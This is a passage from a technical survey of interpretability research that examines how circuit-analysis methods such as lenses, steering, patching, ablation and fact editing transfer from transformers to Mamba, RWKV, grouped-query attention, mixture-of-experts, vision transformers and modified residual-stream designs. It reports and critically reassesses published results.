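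If a single later neuron reads the combination, a description of that neuron could reveal it, and Cammarata expects every explanation to constrain those around it as more of the network is explained. But hundreds of later neurons might each respond to the combination slightly, and then no single description would reveal it. Checking combinations one by one isn't feasible, since GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

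Describing each neuron in the modular addition network as a wave at one frequency would not have explained the computation either. The explanation also required the trigonometric identity that combines the waves, and a test that replaced most of the neurons with formulas at once. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues are a step toward such a test, but they measure how well a description repairs the ablation of one neuron. Replacing many neurons in a language model would be much harder, because errors can build up through the layers, as Ameisen and colleagues found with transcoder features.

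## Transfer to other architectures

Most language-model results so far come from transformers with a single residual stream, and engineers keep changing both the attention and the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

"Transfer" can mean three things. A *concept* transfers if its definition fits something in the new architecture. For example, "residual stream" fits any network whose layers add to a running total. A *method* transfers if researchers can run it on the new architecture and get useful results. A *circuit* transfers if the new model does the task with corresponding parts in corresponding roles. A method's success is only weak evidence that a circuit transfers, because a method like activation patching works on any network whose activations can be overwritten, including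 one that solves the task quite differently.

### A state across positions and a stream across layers

An attention head can read from every earlier position. A *recurrent* network instead carries information forward in a *hidden state* of fixed size, which it updates at each token. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of the same size.

Mamba is also a *state-space model*. Each of its layers has many parallel channels. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give equations for a channel that amount to

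hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜcₜ,
yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + Dcₜ.

Here cₜ is the channel's input at position t, yₜ is its output, hₜ is its state (a short list of numbers), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A, B and C depend on the current activations. A step size Δ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the current input. Each entry of A is e^(−Δr), where r is a learned positive number, and B is proportional to Δ. With r = 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old state and writes almost nothing new, while a step size of 3 keeps 5 percent and writes the current input strongly.

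The state belongs to one layer and runs along the text, while the residual stream at each position still runs from layer to layer. In Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, the update to the stream x is

new x = x + W(s ⊗ g),

where ⊗ also multiplies entry by entry. The vector s comes from a path with a short convolution, which mixes the current position with the three before it, then a nonlinear function and the state-space step. The *gate* g depends only on the current position. This one block replaces both the attention block and the MLP.

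Because each block only adds to the stream, direct logit attribution still works. Virtual weights also still connect the writing matrix W of one layer to the reading matrices of later ones. Attention patterns survive in a changed form. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

yₜ = Dcₜ + Σⱼ αₜⱼcⱼ, where αₜⱼ = Cₜ · (Aₜ ⊙ … ⊙ Aⱼ₊₁ ⊙ Bⱼ).

The number αₜⱼ acts like an attention weight from position t to position j. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, a token three positions back has a weight of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Each channel also has its own pattern of weights, whereas all 64 dimensions of a typical attention head share one. Because of the gate and the convolution's nonlinear function, we can't summarize the rest of the block as a single OV matrix.

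### Lenses and steering in recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested methods that use only the residual stream. They trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly showed the input tokens, because the Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

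To steer the models, the team averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not, then added this vector to the residual stream. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, so the training data is unlikely to explain any difference between them. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on several behaviours.

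Recurrent models can also be steered through their hidden state. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for the state from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it once, just before the response of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV, and the model told its story about a dog in French. One addition can be enough because the state carries it forward. In the Mamba equations, a vector v added to the state still contributes A ⊙ v at the next token, and fades only as fast as the layer decays its state. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering the stream alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

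Probing also transferred. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They then trained probes for the correct answer on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured the chance that a probe scores a true example above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over eight probe variants, this chance was 0.71 for Mamba and 0.67 for BTLM. On two of the 11 tasks, both models stayed at about 0.5. These results support the idea that methods transfer, but the study did not look for circuits.

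### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. They patched activations from prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" into the same prompt about Pelé, and measured how far this restored the probability of "basketball". Across 400 facts, two places in the stream mattered most in Mamba: the last token of the name in early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier researchers had found the same two places in GPT models.

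Mamba's components matched those of transformers less closely. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the name and attention outputs matter at the end of the prompt. Mamba's state-space outputs, like attention outputs, mattered only at the end. No Mamba component mattered only at the name, though the gate came closest, with weak effects. Recall in Mamba therefore has clear stages by layer and position, but its components do not split those stages between them as attention and MLPs do.

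The researchers also edited facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix, W. If W receives the vector k for a subject, ROME adds a rank-one matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k is close to a vector that produces the new answer. In transformers, W is in an MLP. In Mamba, ROME worked on any of three matrices across a range of early and middle layers, and worked best on the matrix that writes to the residual stream. This is useful for editing, but because edits succeeded in several places, they can't establish where Mamba stores a fact.

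Another test replaced the model's computation for each relation, such as person to sport, with a single linear map plus a constant. These maps reproduced more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Attention blocking transferred only in part. In a transformer, an experimenter can block attention from one position to another and leave everything else unchanged. In Mamba, information from all earlier positions passes through the convolution into the same state, so Sharma and colleagues could block a token's information only from *all* later positions. Blocking the subject's information reduced the probability of the right answer most in the early layers and around layers 43 to 48. This agrees with what others had found in GPT models, but the positions between the subject and the end of the prompt also lost the information, so the test cannot isolate what the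 last position reads.

The team suspects that the similarity arises because the models read text in order. Whatever its architecture, a model that reads in order can't recognize a name until it reaches the name's last token.

### The indirect-object task without heads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt had three names. In one, Lucas, Lauren and Isaac go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, so the model should answer "Lucas". Mamba has no attention heads, so they used whole layers as units and divided them further by token position, convolution and state-space step where necessary.

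Patching and zero ablation both singled out layers 0 and 39. To find out which layers move information between positions, the researchers replaced the inputs to the convolutions in every layer with inputs from a corrupted prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82 percent of the sets, so it probably works mainly within each position.

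Next, they patched separate parts of the convolution in layer 39. Patching the part that reads the previous position had the largest effect at the token after each name, which means the layer shifts information about names one position forward. They could also make the model output a different name by using averaged activations to change the inputs to the state-space step. This suggests that the layer represents names linearly, with different vectors for a name's first and second mention.

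These experiments are good evidence that circuit methods work on Mamba, but they are not evidence that Mamba has the circuit of 26 heads found in GPT-2, with its separate steps for detecting, suppressing and copying names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used an automatic search to select a set of connections that does the task, but such a search does not show what each part does. Layer 39 may look like a bottleneck partly because a layer is a much larger unit than a head.

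The evidence of a shared circuit is more direct for induction. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mamba's induction circuits are structurally analogous to those in transformers. It also reports that Mamba writes a token's information into the state at the next position, which agrees with the shift in layer 39. This shift would help with induction because, at the B in "A B", the layer has information about both tokens and can store the fact that B followed A. Olsson and colleagues gave a single attention layer the same ability by smearing its keys.

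Wang, Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Mamba and transformer models and found that most features were similar. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of features transfer between Mamba and transformer circuits, with an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. Both results may be right, because two features can be active on the same text and still have different effects. If so, matching activations are not enough to show that a circuit has transferred.

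### Grouped-query attention

*Grouped-query attention* is a smaller architectural change that is already common in transformers. In standard *multi-head attention*, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Grouped-query attention instead has several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. Each query head still has a QK and an OV product, so the algebra does not change, but all heads in a group use the same values.

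Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention makes circuits easier to find. He compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table gives the number of ablations needed to cause 80 percent of the possible damage, from the smallest to the largest model in each family:

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
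|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts each model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The differences are large, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges this and calls for matched models trained with and without grouped queries. The factual prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions.

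The unit of ablation also complicates the comparison with Pythia. Removing one shared value head affects every query head that uses it: seven in the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models and six in the middle one. If each counted ablation removes a whole group, the induction results of 2, 6 and 6 could correspond to as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads. At those upper limits, the two larger Qwen2.5 models would need about as many query heads as Pythia, or more.

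In those two models, the most important head is in layer 0 for both the indirect-object task and factual recall. Damage to this layer might disrupt the processing of any text. Venkatesh's control does not rule this out, because it ablated random heads in middle layers. He also describes a sudden change in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating all the heads in layer 0 does far more damage in the larger models (97 and 93 percent, compared with 36 percent in the smallest), but the number of ablations listed for the smallest model is eight in the paper's text and one in its table.

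Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a difference in the opposite direction. They set single heads to zero in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Zeroing the most damaging head changed 43 to 63 percent of answers in the four models labelled multi-head, and 20 percent in the two labelled grouped-query. But two of the four are Qwen2.5 models, which Venkatesh lists as grouped-query. With corrected labels, the grouped-query models range from 20 to 63 percent and the two multi-head models are at 43 and 47 percent, so there is no clear difference. Neither study establishes how grouped-query attention affects circuits.

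### From small models to larger ones

If circuits in small and large models correspond, researchers could do the compute-intensive search for circuits on the small one. Lieberum and colleagues tested circuit methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2023. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques worked, but the meaning of the components they found remained only partly clear.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learned a correspondence between two models' components. They start with an importance score for every head and MLP in the small model. A learned matrix turns these scores into a number m between 0 and 1 for every component of the large model, whose activation becomes

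m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation.

With m = 0.8, a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of −1, the result is 1.4. Training adjusts the matrix to keep the large model's output close to its output on the clean prompt, and penalizes large values of m. The large model therefore needs many training runs of this kind, but no separate circuit search for each new task.

The table shows results on multiple-choice questions. The scores are areas under the faithfulness curve, as in MIB, and the last column subtracts the random score from both the transferred and the direct one:

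| Models | Random | Transferred | Direct search | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
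| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Recovery was high only where the direct search did badly. On Llama-3 3B, the direct search scored 0.25 to 0.28 on the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks, hardly better than random, so a transferred circuit could easily beat it.

The learned matrix carried some information between tasks. When the researchers trained it on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, Llama-3 3B scored 0.44 on average, against 0.38 for the direct search. Matching layers by relative depth gave 0.25 on every task. Shuffling the small model's scores usually removed most of the benefit, but on one set of science questions it lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.40. On that task, the matrix had mostly learned which components of the large model are generally useful.

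Shao and colleagues' method predicts which components matter, and one small-model head can contribute to the scores of many large-model components. A successful prediction therefore does not show that matched components do the same job.

Similar activations are even weaker evidence. Usama and Chang measured how consistently pairs of models treat the same inputs as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of untrained models scored 0.86, and pairs of trained models scored 0.61. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture and the input, before a network has learned any circuit.

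### Experts and image patches

The update of a mixture-of-experts layer, like those in OLMoE, is a weighted sum over its small MLPs, or *experts*:

Σₑ gₑ(x)MLPₑ(x),

where gₑ is the weight given to expert e, and is zero for experts that the layer does not use. The layer still adds to the stream, and each expert's neurons still have a privileged basis, so neuron methods transfer, as Tigges and colleagues showed on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

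Routing complicates interventions in mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a layer uses only the expert with the highest score, and two experts score 1.0 and 0.9. If an earlier head contributed 0.2 to the first score, removing that head lowers the score to 0.8, and the layer switches to the second expert, which has different neurons. Researchers can hold the routing fixed to isolate the head's other effects, or recompute it to measure the total effect. Edge attribution patching can miss the switch because it uses a gradient, which describes only small changes that leave the chosen experts the same.

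A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so the stream and the attention equations carry over directly. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this structure to split the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into contributions from each head and patch. Some heads specialized in properties such as colour or location. Ablating heads associated with location improved the model's accuracy at classifying birds in photographs with misleading backgrounds. This result supports the interpretation of these heads, much as removing a dog-head detector did in InceptionV1.

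### Hyper-connections

Some newer designs change the residual stream itself. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with several parallel streams. If there are n streams and a block produces the update u, the rules are

block input = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ,
new xᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢu.

The numbers in a determine how much the block reads from each stream, those in b determine how much it writes to each, and H determines how the streams mix between blocks. An ordinary transformer is the case with one stream and a = b = H = 1.

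An earlier block's output still reaches later blocks as a separate term in a sum, but mixing changes its size. If the early block writes with the matrix W and a later one reads with R, the virtual weights between them are

c · RW,

where c multiplies the b of the early block, the mixing matrices in between, and the a of the later block. Suppose there are two streams, each keeping 80 percent of itself and taking 20 percent of the other. If the early block writes only to the first stream and the later one reads only from the second, c is 0.2 after one mixing step and 0.32 after two. In the single-stream algebra, c is always 1, so the distance between two layers does not matter. With hyper-connections, it does.

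The mixing can also depend on the current activations. Researchers then cannot calculate c from the weights alone and must fix it at its value on a given prompt, as they do with attention patterns.

Unrestricted mixing can also make the signal grow or shrink over many layers. A signal that grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer is about 300 times larger after 60 layers. In 2025, DeepSeek proposed *manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, which require the entries of H to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same properties, so mixing alone cannot amplify the streams.

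The constraint also restores part of the original algebra. Because each column sums to one, mixing leaves the total of all streams unchanged:

Σᵢ new xᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ + (Σᵢ bᵢ)u.

This total is an ordinary residual stream that changes only when a block writes to it. If the model adds up its streams before the unembedding, direct logit attribution works as before, except that each update is multiplied by the sum of its b values. A logit lens on the total also makes sense. But later blocks may read the streams in unequal proportions, so the total does not determine what they receive.

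Applying the same rotation to every stream still leaves the model unchanged, apart from the limits that normalization imposes, because H only adds and scales whole vectors. Across the streams, the constraint allows renumbering but excludes most other changes of basis, so a single stream may be a more meaningful unit than a single coordinate. Patching one stream at a time would test this.

### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

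Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the stream in order to make models easier to interpret. Attention writes only to a token stream t, and MLPs write only to a context stream e. Queries, keys and MLPs read the sum t + e, but values come from t alone. If we hold the attention patterns and normalization fixed, the token stream changes by

new tᵢ = tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)tⱼ.

No MLP output appears in this equation, so the token stream is a linear function of the embeddings at every depth, and path expansion through the heads no longer stops at the first MLP. MLPs still affect where heads attend, and they contribute directly to the logits through the context stream. The number of paths still grows exponentially with depth.

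In a stricter version, the token stream always holds the original embeddings, and all updates go to the context stream. Every head then moves information directly from the input tokens, as first-layer heads do in an ordinary transformer. This removes V-composition, and therefore virtual attention heads, but keeps Q- and K-composition.

In small models trained on school materials, splitting the residual stream in two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or to 2.66 in the stricter version. Kerce and Fox also limit how heads exchange information, and report that their recommended limit raises the loss by only 2.5 percent. But the baseline for that figure already has two streams, so it excludes the increase caused by the split. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the effect on loss at larger scales is unknown.

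Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, while setting the context stream to zero raised it to 3.12. Filling the token stream with random embeddings gave a loss of 3.65. The paper describes this as worse than zeros, but 3.65 is lower than 3.89. The ablations show that both streams matter, but not what either one computes.

Kerce and Fox leave detailed circuit analysis to future work, but they looked for heads that link a pronoun or description to the thing it refers to. In a version that keeps the heads separate, one head attended most strongly to the correct earlier word in 48.3 percent of examples, compared with 25 to 30 percent for heads in the version with unrestricted mixing. This is evidence that the head specializes in where it attends. Ablating the head would show whether the model uses it.
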